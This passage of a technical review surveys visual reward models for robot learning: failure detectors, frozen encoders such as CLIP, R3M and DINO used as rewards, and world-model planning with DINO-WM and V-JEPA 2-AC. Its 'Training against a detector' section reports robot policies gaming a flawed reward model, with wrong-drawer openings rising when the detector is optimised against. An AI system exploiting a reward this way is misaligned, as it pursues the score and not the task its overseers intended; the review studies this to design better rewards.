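This source has only 30 videos, all of staged failures, so the rates are rough. Gemini's rate was 43% in another run with different settings. RoboFAC's perfect score is misleading, because it answers "failure" to almost everything. But in their written reasoning, the models also tended to predict success when the evidence was unclear. Mistaking failure for success is the more harmful error for an agent in training, as the experiment with withheld and unearned rewards in the RIG section showed.

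Detectors did best when they could judge the outcome by seeing which object had moved, and worst when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly. Cropping the video to the region that shows the outcome raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points, so small details seem to be part of the difficulty, as they are for autoencoders.

Specialised training doesn't reliably carry over to new settings. In *FailBench*, all five specialised detectors that could be compared with the general models they were built from did worse than those models. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a detector on 52,598 records of robot attempts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by the same type of robot. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC (the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure)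 was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for the model before this training.

An imperfect detector can still help if no policy trains against it. *Guardian* (2025) used its detector to check a robot's work during simulated tasks, which raised average success from 45% to 54%.

### Training against a detector

Optimising a policy against a detector makes the detector's errors matter more. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a simulated robot's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a general reward model. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's true signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

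On similar attempts, Robometer's built-in success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. Its overall AUROC was still high, at 0.850, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. The AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures alone was 0.539, close to guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises reward while keeping the policy close to the original, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where *r* is the attempt's reward and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with mean rewards of 0.64 and 0.61. The remaining 69% averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned the mean reward for its type and β were 0.5, the new shares would be about 30%, 23% and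 47%. Wrong-drawer failures increase even though successes score higher, because both score much higher than the attempts they replace.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the true signal.

VICE would have added the robot's wrong-drawer attempts to its negative examples, but Robometer stayed fixed throughout training. In a related drawer experiment, a classifier trained on labelled outcomes raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. On the physical robot, policies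 trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as those trained with the original score.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, learn a reward from successful demonstrations alone and keep it fixed. Their model predicts how the latent should change over the next half second of a successful attempt. It then compares this predicted change, Δẑ, with the actual change, Δz:

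cos(Δz, Δẑ) · m − 0.3 (1 − m), where m = exp( −| log( ‖Δẑ‖ / ‖Δz‖ ) | )

A change in the right direction scores 1 if it is the right size and 0.35 if it is half that size. A change in the opposite direction scores −1. Standing still scores about −0.3, even if the scene looks almost finished.

On 400 recordings from a real robot, this reward separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer. All the failures came from a trained policy, while 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, so part of the separation could reflect differences between human and robot movement.

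The training results are more direct evidence about exploitation. On a simulated microwave-closing task, Zhang and colleagues measured the true success rate of the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest model reward. It was 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine, a model that rewards apparent progress. Robo-Dopamine is a weak comparison, because it ranked failures above successes more often than not on the real recordings. Dream2Reward also needs recordings of whole successful attempts, whereas VICE needs only their outcomes.

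## CLIP, R3M and DINO: frozen pretrained encoders as ready-made rewards

VICE's success classifier needs example images for every new task. A frozen encoder, trained beforehand on other data and then left unchanged, needs none because its latent distance can serve directly as the reward. Since the encoder wasn't trained for the task, this reward is useful only if the encoder happens to represent the parts of the scene that the task changes.

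### What each encoder learns to record

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that share one latent space. It learned from more than 400 million internet images and their captions. For image latents iₙ and caption latents tₙ in a training batch, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, give the loss for pair *k* as

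−log [ exp(i_k · t_k / τ) / Σₙ exp(i_k · tₙ / τ) ] − log [ exp(i_k · t_k / τ) / Σₙ exp(iₙ · t_k / τ) ]

The first term is small when the image matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch. The second is small when the caption matches its own image much better than the other images. τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP therefore has to encode whatever distinguishes one caption from another. A caption like "a mug on a table" stays true when the mug moves 5 cm, so the loss does little to make the encoder represent the movement.

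R3M learned from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video that people filmed from their own point of view while cooking, assembling things and so on. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, combined three kinds of training. One takes frames *i*, *j* and *k* in order from the same clip, plus a frame from another video, and minimises

−log [ e^(−d_ij) / ( e^(−d_ij) + e^(−d_ik) + e^(−d_other) ) ]

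where each *d* is the Euclidean distance from frame *i*. If the distances are 1 to the next frame, 2 to the later frame and 5 to the other video, the loss is 0.33. If the next frame is at 2 and the later one at 1, it is 1.33. Another loss trains a network to judge from two latents whether the change between them matches the clip's written description. A penalty on large values keeps the latent compact.

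R3M should therefore keep what changes during an action and what people mention when they describe it, and drop static backgrounds. But the time loss only orders frames around frame *i*. It doesn't make the distance to a goal fall steadily, and the wearer's head movements can also help order the frames.

DINO is trained without captions or labels. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, which is a slowly updated copy of the student. The two networks receive different crops of the same image. This training does little to make the whole-image latent record exactly where an object is, because the object appears in different places in different crops. But DINO also produces a vector for each small square patch of the image. These patch vectors tend to distinguish one object from another, and each corresponds to a known location in the image.

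### One pooled vector or a grid of patches

Suppose an encoder divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which gives a grid of 256 patches. The image covers 80 cm of table, so each patch covers 5 cm. A mug fills a block of 2 by 2 patches, and a mug patch's vector differs from a table patch's by a length of 1. If each vector depended only on what its own patch showed, the distances to the goal image would be:

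| Mug's distance from its target | Distance between averaged vectors | Distance over the whole grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cm | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 cm | 0 | 2.83 |
| 40 cm | 0 | 2.83 |

Averaging ("pooling") the patch vectors erases the movement completely, because the movement only reorders them. The distance between unpooled grids does reflect a shift of 5 cm, but it stops growing once the mug no longer overlaps its target, as pixel distance does. Patch vectors can therefore help a robot tell "nearly there" from "done", but they give it no guidance from further away.

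In real encoders, every patch's vector also depends on its surroundings and its own position, so the average changes a little and the plateau isn't perfectly flat. Pooling still greatly lowered success when Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE-Bench*, trained one type of policy on 12 simulated kitchen tasks with different frozen encoders. Replacing the patches with their average cut success from 32.3% to 9.9% for DINOv2 and from 31.2% to 6.4% for DINOv3. This test measured policies, not distances, but a distance can't recover information that pooling has removed either.

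### Goals from another scene

To produce a goal image of the robot's own kitchen, someone has to do the task first. Cui and colleagues asked whether a frozen encoder could instead work with photographs from the internet, sketches or written instructions, which are easier to supply. For instance, pictures of another microwave would be enough to specify the task of opening the robot's.

They compared the encoders by comparing changes. The user supplies a "before" image g₀ and an "after" image g_f, and the score of the robot's current view x_t is

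cos( ψ(x_t) − ψ(x₀), ψ(g_f) − ψ(g₀) )

where ψ is the encoder and x₀ is the robot's first view. Subtracting the "before" latents removes much of what differs between the two kitchens. With image goals, this worked better on average than comparing the latents directly or using Euclidean distance.

For example, suppose the third number of a latent records how far a microwave door is open, and the other two describe the room. The internet pictures give (0, 4, 0) before and (0, 4, 2) after. The robot's view starts at (5, 1, 0) and becomes (5, 1, 2) when the door is open. The cosine similarity between this final view and the "after" picture is only 0.33, although the task is finished. The changes are (0, 0, 2) in both scenes, so their similarity is 1. But cosine similarity ignores length, so a half-open door, with a change of (0, 0, 1), also scores 1, and the rule cannot distinguish it from a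 fully open one.

The main test used recordings of a simulated robot arm opening doors and turning stove knobs. Each encoder ranked the recorded images, and the score was the share of its top 25 that really showed the goal. These are averages over six tasks, with recordings of one task at a time:

| Goal | ResNet50 | MoCo | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images of the same scene | 77.7% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
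| Internet images | 29.9% | 43.3% | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 24.8% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| Text | not applicable | not applicable | 9.8% |

ResNet50 learned to classify labelled photographs, and MoCo learned from the same photographs without the labels. When the recordings mixed all the tasks, CLIP scored 77.3% with images of the same scene, 37.0% with internet images and 0% with text. Picking images at random would score 11.4%, so CLIP's text goals were useless here, even though CLIP is trained to match text to images.

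Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With internet images, CLIP scored 92% on the microwave but only 13% and 18% on the two stove knobs. With images of the same scene, it scored 98% or more on both knobs, so its latent recorded the small change. With internet images, it failed to match that change to the same change on a different stove.

CLIP's lead did not carry over to real video. On handheld footage of people opening doors, laptops and ovens, CLIP's top choices showed the goal in 47% of cases, against 90% for both ResNet50 and MoCo. The kitchen results alone are therefore not enough to choose an encoder for a new setting.

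Cui and colleagues also used the internet-image score as a reward for training on recordings. The resulting policy earned 90.8% of an expert's return, while a policy that copied the recorded actions earned 80.7%. The result is encouraging, but the test was undemanding because the policy never explored and so had little chance to find views that scored well by mistake. They note that the score is sensitive to the robot's arm blocking the view, and that the method doesn't suit tasks defined by an object's position. RIG's puck-pushing task would be one of those.

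### A sentence as the goal

Text goals worked much better for a simulated humanoid. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) trained the humanoid with soft actor-critic. The reward at each step was the cosine similarity between CLIP's latent for the current view and its latent for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

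They also proposed a correction for irrelevant parts of the image. The user adds a baseline sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", which describes the scene without the goal. Let **s**, **g** and **b** be the latents of the view, the goal sentence and the baseline, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the straight line through **b** and **g**. The reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj_L(**s**) + (1 − α) · **s** − **g** ‖²

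where proj_L(**s**) is the point on the line nearest to **s**. With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the position along the line from baseline to goal counts.

Suppose **b** = (1, 0, 0) and **g** = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the third dimension records something irrelevant, such as the background. A view of the robot kneeling against an odd background has the embedding (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), and a view of it standing as usual has the embedding (1, 0, 0).

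| View | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kneeling, odd background | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Standing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The plain cosine reward is higher for standing, but projecting the view even halfway towards the line reverses the order. This correction relies on the line capturing everything the task depends on. Two short sentences can't guarantee that, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune.

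The main humanoid results use α = 0. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Each figure is for the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, so it doesn't show how often training works.

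Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that this robot, which has round feet, may be unable to stand on one leg. Crossed arms and hands on hips both look much like ordinary standing, and they think CLIP can't separate such small differences in pose. The baseline sentence did not help with any of these three tasks, and larger α made the results worse.

The picture also has to look like CLIP's training images. In the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. In Mountain Car, training failed with the standard line drawing and succeeded once the hill and car had realistic textures.

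### The effect of model size

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the robot to kneel using rewards from four sizes of CLIP. The robot succeeded 100% of the time with the largest model and never with the three smaller ones, over two training runs per model. The researchers also measured how well each reward separated kneeling from other poses in images labelled by a person. For a yes-or-no task like this, their measure is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels, so 0 is perfect and 0.71 means no relation. This measure fell smoothly as model size increased and did not predict the jump in success.

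This may be partly because the labelled images came from a robot trained with the largest model. They don't include the poses that a smaller model would have rewarded by mistake, which a policy trained with that model would learn to reach.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger CLIP-style models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents in two other visual settings. Model size probably also contributes to the gap between the humanoid and kitchen text goals, since the largest model came out after the original CLIP. The tasks also differ, because kneeling changes the outline of the main object in the picture, while turning a knob changes a small part of a crowded scene.

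### Raw distances under a stronger search

A distance can look reasonable on recorded images and still fail when a planner searches for actions that minimise it. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) tested this using the Euclidean distance between embeddings from four general encoders: R3M, CLIP, MoCo and a ResNet50 trained on labels. The reward for each step was how much it reduced the distance to the goal image.

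VIP, the paper's own encoder, was trained on human video to make the distance between a frame and the clip's last frame reflect the discounted number of steps left. All five encoders had the same network architecture, so they differed mainly in training method and data.

A simulated arm had to complete 12 kitchen tasks, seen from three camera positions. The planner tested its candidate actions in the simulator itself, which avoided the prediction errors of a world model. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks with the standard search. It was also the only encoder to make real progress when the arm started far from the object.

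Giving the planner more candidates raised VIP's success to 44%, but often made results worse with the R3M and ResNet50 distances. A larger search finds sequences with better scores, so if success falls, the best-scoring sequences can't be the successful ones. Several of the general encoders led the planner to move the arm further from its pose in the goal image, whereas in the ROLL experiments even a poor distance got the arm into place.

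R3M's distance did better on a physical robot, where it only had to sort recorded steps. Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations per task. One policy copied all the recorded actions equally, and another gave more weight to steps that brought the latent closer to the goal image's:

| Task | R3M, equal weights | R3M, weighted by distance | VIP, equal weights | VIP, weighted by distance |
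| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a drawer | 10% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Place a toy melon | 0% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 0% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 10 attempts, so the gain with the bottle could be chance, but the gain with the drawer is too large for that. R3M's distance did not help with the two multi-stage tasks. The policies also used R3M's latents as their input, so the distance may not be the only cause of the zeros.

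### Good features for a policy, poor features for a distance

R3M's weak results as a reward are consistent with its reputation as an encoder, because Nair and colleagues tested it only as the input to policies that imitated demonstrations. They left its use as a reward to later work. Across 12 simulated tasks, policies with R3M succeeded 62% of the time, more than 10 percentage points above those with CLIP, MoCo or a classifier's features. In a real apartment, with 20 demonstrations per task, policies averaged 56% success over five tasks with R3M and 24% with CLIP.

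A policy network learns how much weight to give each number in a latent, while Euclidean distance weights them all equally. Suppose that opening a cabinet changes one number by 0.1 and that moving the arm out of the way changes others by a vector of length 5. A policy can learn to multiply the first number by 50. But while the arm is out of place, opening the cabinet lowers the Euclidean distance by only 0.001. A large background mismatch hides progress on a task in the same way.

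An encoder's success as a policy's input is therefore weak evidence that it gives a good distance, and that success doesn't carry over reliably to other policies. Liang and colleagues ranked 20 encoders on two sets of tasks, and the rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.43. DINOv3 came fourth in the kitchen tasks and thirteenth in a set of tabletop tasks for two arms. CLIP came last in the kitchen tasks and eighteenth in the tabletop tasks, although it had been the best of three encoders at recognising goals in the simulated kitchen used by Cui and colleagues.

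### Training a small head on frozen features

Much recent work keeps the frozen encoder but replaces the fixed distance formula with a trained head, a small network that turns the features into a score. The head can give more weight to a cabinet door than Euclidean distance does, but it needs training data about progress, so the reward is no longer ready-made.

*VLD* (2025) trains a head for navigation on frozen DINOv2 patches. The head learns from about 3,000 hours of recordings to predict how many steps separate the current view from a goal, which can be an image or text. The paper scores these predictions with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On routes of up to 20 steps through simulated buildings, VIP's plain latent distance scored 0.29, so about 65% of pairs were in the right order. At 100 steps it scored 0.17, or about 59%. *VLD*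 reports better ordering with its own head, but navigation was a hard test for VIP, which was trained on videos of people handling objects.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) object to treating visual similarity as a measure of progress. They use DINOv3's patch vectors and discard its whole-image vector. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 patches of 384 numbers each. A learned projection reduces each patch to four numbers, and the reward head receives all 4,096 in a fixed order, so it can learn what matters at each place in the image. The latent of a written goal rescales and shifts the values inside the head, so the same network can score either opening or closing a door. The model uses two camera views in case one is blocked.

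The head learns from pairs of images whose true rewards differ. If Δs is the first image's score minus the second's, the loss is

log( 1 + exp( −y Δs / τ ) )

where y is 1 if the first image has the higher true reward and −1 if the second does. With τ = 2, a score difference of 2 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.31, and the same difference in the wrong direction gives 1.31. The loss never asks for a particular score, only for the right order.

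Krack and colleagues trained the head on recordings of expert and random behaviour from 24 simulated tasks. On new recordings, it correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs of images whose rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the task's range. Accuracy fell for larger gaps, probably because some images look almost identical but have very different rewards, such as just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. These figures use the best camera and wording for each task, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower for a user who has to choose them in advance.

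The training rewards came from hand-written formulas for the simulator. Rewarding DINO therefore still requires someone to write a reward, but this happens during training, when the objects' positions are available from the simulator. A robot that has only cameras can then use the learned reward.

A head can also do worse than the raw features. Röfer, Shekarriz and colleagues (2026), in *Cleanly-DINO*, used DINOv2 patches to tell which parts of a surface were still dirty. They represented "dirty" and "clean" by average latents taken from recordings of cleaning, and scored every patch by its position between the two. These are the AUROCs for ranking clean patches above dirty ones:

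| Features | All changed patches used for training | Unreliable patches removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw DINOv2 | 0.702 | 0.721 |
| Raw DINOv3 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| DINOv2 with a trained linear head | 0.621 | 0.763 |

A patch's latent can change because something near it changed, so some patches seemed to go from dirty to clean when they had not. These errors were in the head's training data until Röfer and colleagues removed patches whose latents had moved in an unusual direction. Even then, the head's lead over raw DINOv2 was within the margin of error. Röfer and colleagues also found that DINOv3's vectors depend heavily on a patch's position. This is a drawback when the same standard of "clean" has to apply at every position, but probably not for Krack and colleagues' head, which treats each position separately.

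With the trained head, a physical robot found and wiped sauce stains on a wooden table and on regularly patterned tablecloths, but on a dark floral tablecloth it marked the whole table as dirty. One demonstration from a new setting improved the AUROC more than any number of demonstrations from other settings.

Röfer and colleagues also trained simulated wiping agents with rewards from two methods that learn progress from the order of video frames. These agents did about as well as those trained with Cleanly-DINO's reward, even though the two methods had a lower AUROC, at most 0.66. The researchers concluded that, for this task, a reward that detects any relevant change is enough, and that knowing where the change happened adds nothing.

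## DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC: planning towards a goal image in frozen features

A frozen encoder can also provide the latent space for a world model, as in DINO-WM (2024) and V-JEPA 2-AC (2025). Both train only a predictor, which learns how each action changes the encoder's latents, and the robot reaches a goal image by planning. Neither uses a reward or trains a policy, so the robot chooses between plans only by their predicted latent distance to the goal.

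### The cross-entropy method

Both systems search for actions with the cross-entropy method:

1. Encode the current view and the goal image to get z₀ and z_g.
2. Sample N action sequences, each T steps long, from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Run each sequence through the world model to predict its final latent, ẑ_T.
4. Score each sequence by its terminal cost, such as ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖².
5. Keep the K sequences with the lowest costs, and fit the Gaussian's mean and variance to them.
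6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Carry out the first action or the first few, take a new picture and start again from step 1.

Suppose a puck is at 0 on a line and its target is at 2. A plan has one action, which moves the puck by the size of the action, and the latent is simply the puck's position. With six samples per round, the search might go like this:

| Round | Sampled actions | Best three | New mean | New standard deviation |
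| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 | 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.63 | 0.29 |

The spread shrinks from round to round, so the search can settle on a worse action before it finds the best one. In the first section's example of the agent at the wall, if no sample gets far enough past the doorway, the samples that stay at the wall score best, and the next round samples around them.

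### Changing the objective without retraining the world model

The predictor learns only to match the next latent. The goal image and the distance are first used at step 4, so a researcher can replace the distance without changing the world model. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes this division, which comes from a design by Yann LeCun. A world model predicts the results of candidate actions, a separate cost module scores them, and a planner picks the plan with the lowest cost. The same world model can then be used for new tasks without retraining. In RIG, by contrast, the policy learns from the distance, so a new distance requires more training.

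Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, changed only which predicted step the planner scores. Their planners predicted H steps ahead but executed only the first K actions before replanning, so the score at step H was for a state the robot might never reach. Scoring the predicted latent at step K instead fixed planning in Push-T and TwoRoom.

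Replacing the objective doesn't change the latents, so the new objective still can't use information the encoder left out. It may also favour action sequences whose outcomes the world model predicts badly.

### DINO-WM

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built their world model on the patch vectors of DINOv2. The encoder turns an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers each, or 75,264 numbers in total. A predictor with about 19 million parameters receives the patch vectors of up to three recent frames, with the robot's action attached to every patch, and learns to minimise

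‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

Several frames show how fast things are moving. In most of the tasks, each prediction covers five actions. The planning cost is the squared error between the whole predicted grid and the goal image's grid.

Freezing the encoder also prevents collapse, which can happen when the encoder and predictor train together. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe using pretrained features as one of two prominent ways to avoid collapse, the other being to add a training loss term that keeps latents apart.

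Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM in simulation. In Maze, a ball with momentum has to reach a position. In Wall, the agent has to go through a door into another room. In Reach, a two-part arm has to match a whole pose, and in Push-T both the agent and the T-shaped block have to match the goal image. Most of the training recordings showed random movement, but those for Push-T were replays of expert demonstrations with added noise.

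They also trained world models on other frozen encoders and compared them with DreamerV3, which learns its own encoder by reconstructing images. These are the success rates over 50 pairs of starts and goals:

| Latents | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 patches (DINO-WM) | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2 whole-image vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
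| ResNet-18 | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |

Planning with patch features clearly worked better than planning with a single vector for the whole image in three of the four tasks. But a different encoder changes the predictions as well as the distance, and images decoded from the whole-image model's predictions matched the real outcomes less closely. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better distance.

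DINO-WM also did best in two tasks with a simulated arm, rearranging a rope and gathering about a hundred loose particles into a square, though each task had only 10 trials. Another baseline, TD-MPC2, scored 0% in all four tasks in the table. It normally uses rewards to shape its latents, but Zhou and colleagues gave it none, so its score is weak evidence of how well it works in its usual setting.

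Inaccurate predictions can limit success even when the distance measure is adequate. DINO-WM succeeded in 8% of Push-T trials when trained on 200 recordings, 48% with 1,000, and 92% with 18,500. The encoder and distance measure stayed the same, so better predictions account for the improvement.

These tasks suit a distance over the whole image because nearly everything that can move is part of the goal. In Push-T, the agent's position counts towards success, whereas in LEXA's kitchen tasks only the objects counted. The Push-T goals were also at most 25 steps away, which helps because latent distances are less reliable over longer ranges, as the next section shows.

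When Zhou and colleagues trained on many wall layouts and tested on new ones, DINO-WM succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 76% for DreamerV3. With blocks of unfamiliar shapes, DINO-WM succeeded in only 34% of trials and DreamerV3 in 18%. Zhou and colleagues attribute DINO-WM's low score to the difficulty of inferring how an unfamiliar shape will move.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this kind of planning on physical robots in *V-JEPA 2*. Their encoder, also called V-JEPA 2, learned from a large collection of videos and images by predicting missing parts of clips. They froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor (the "AC" in V-JEPA 2-AC) with about 300 million parameters. The predictor learned from under 62 hours of recordings from the Droid dataset, in which people remotely control a Franka robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts,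 and the training used no rewards or task descriptions.

The planner minimises the L1 distance, ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁. L1 and squared distances can rank states differently. If one state differs from the goal by 3 in a single number, and another differs by 1 in each of four numbers, the first is nearer in L1 distance (3 against 4) but farther in squared distance (9 against 4). Compared with a squared distance, L1 gives more weight to slight differences across the whole image, such as a change in lighting, and less to a large difference in a few patches, such as a misplaced cup.

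Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, without collecting any training data there. Each arm had one ordinary camera. They compared the system with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and also accepts goal images, which they had trained further on Droid. Each figure averages 10 trials in each laboratory:

| Task | Goal images | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
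| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 1 | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 3 | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC has a large lead in most of the tasks that involve an object, but the five-point gap for moving the box could easily be due to chance. The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, which is odd because placing it includes a grasp. The two tests probably differed in their starting positions or in what counted as success.

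The search with V-JEPA 2-AC compared 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, keeping the best 10 each time, and took 16 seconds per action. Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model, measuring distance to the goal in its latent space. In one of the laboratories, the robot using Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. They limited the Cosmos search to 80 samples per round because even then each action took four minutes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the latents.

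### Intermediate goal images

V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead, so it always chose the action with the lowest predicted distance to the goal. This works if every useful step reduces that distance. If the only goal image shows a cup in its new place, the robot could reduce the distance by moving its empty gripper there, as in the pixel-distance example in the first section.

For pick-and-place tasks, a person therefore supplied three pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching at those points whether or not it had reached the current goal. The 80% and 65% success rates depend on a person dividing the task into stages and photographing each one. Assran and colleagues say that doing without these pictures would require a longer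 planning horizon, which would make the search larger and let prediction errors grow.

### Sensitivity to camera position

The predictor has to infer from the image which way a command such as "move 5 cm along the *x* axis" will move the arm. The direction is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked well and kept it for all the experiments.

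They measured the problem by placing the camera at angles from about 35 to 85 degrees around the table. At each angle, they recorded 201 steps of random arm movement and used the planner to infer which action would lead from each frame to the next. The planner's actions were rotated relative to the true ones, and the rotation error changed almost linearly with the camera's angle. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm.

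A rotation error of 30 degrees would turn a 5 cm step towards the goal into 4.3 cm of progress and 2.5 cm of sideways movement. The robot can still reach the goal by a less direct route because it takes a new picture after every action. In three reaching tests, it came within 4 cm of the goal, and the remaining distance fell at every step.

Here the camera stayed in place and the error came from the predictions, unlike in the moved-camera problem described earlier, where the goal image and the current view have different viewpoints. Assran and colleagues suggest correcting the error by making some random movements, measuring the rotation and turning every planned action back by the same angle, but they did not do this in their experiments.

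### Comparing encoders, distances and planners

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC differ in their encoders, distances, predictors and training data. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time. They tested the variants on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks and on 16 videos of a real Franka arm. For the videos, they measured how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones, without executing the plans on a robot.

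DINO encoders clearly beat V-JEPA encoders of the same size. Terver and colleagues think this is because DINO separates objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and the change is easier for the predictor to learn. As in the DINO-WM comparison, changing the encoder affected both the predictions and the distance. DINOv3 clearly improved on DINOv2 only in realistic-looking scenes.

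Euclidean (L2) distance beat L1 with every planner and model, but the predictors were trained on squared error, which may have favoured L2. V-JEPA 2-AC uses L1 for both training and planning, so the result doesn't prove that L1 was the wrong choice for that model.

The best planner depended on the task. Since the world model is a neural network, a planner can use gradient descent, which computes how a small change to each action would affect the cost and then adjusts the actions to lower it. One version of gradient descent did best in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the arm could reach the goal by reducing the distance at every step. In the mazes and in Push-T, gradient descent got stuck in local minima, and the cross-entropy method did much better. Zhou and colleagues saw the same gap when they carried out plans without replanning. The cross-entropy method succeeded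 in 80% of Maze trials and 86% of Push-T trials, compared with 22% and 28% for gradient descent.

Adding the robot's own position readings to the cost also helped consistently:

C = C_image + 0.1 · C_readings

Near the goal, a small movement hardly changes the image distance. Without readings of the robot's state, the Metaworld arm came close to the goal and then moved back and forth around it. Including the readings helps, but the planner then needs the goal state's readings as well as its image. The readings also describe only the robot, so they don't help to position an object.

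Some models accurately predicted the results of long action sequences but still planned badly. Combining the best choices gave success rates of 78.8% in Wall and 70.2% in Push-T, compared with 64.1% and 66.0% for DINO-WM. Zhou and colleagues had reported 96% and 90% for DINO-WM on these tasks. Terver and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs and several late stages of training, and other settings may have differed too, so success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

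### Adapting the distance on a frozen encoder

The first section described a correction that raised success in DotWall. It uses an adapter, a small network that transforms latents before the planner compares them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used it with I-JEPA, a frozen encoder that converts each image into 256 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each. With an adapter A, the planner's cost is the mean squared difference between A(ẑ_T) and A(z_g). The world model still receives the original latents. Before training, the adapter leaves every latent unchanged, so the cost initially equals the ordinary distance.

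The adapter learns from the order of events in successful attempts. If one observation came earlier and another later on the way to the goal, the loss is

max( 0, m + c_later − c_earlier )

where each *c* is the observation's cost relative to the goal image and *m* is a margin. Suppose m is 0.1 and the agent moves away from the goal to reach a doorway, so the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The loss is 0.3, and training changes the adapter to lower the later cost relative to the earlier one. Once the later cost is 0.3 and the earlier one still 0.5, the loss is zero.

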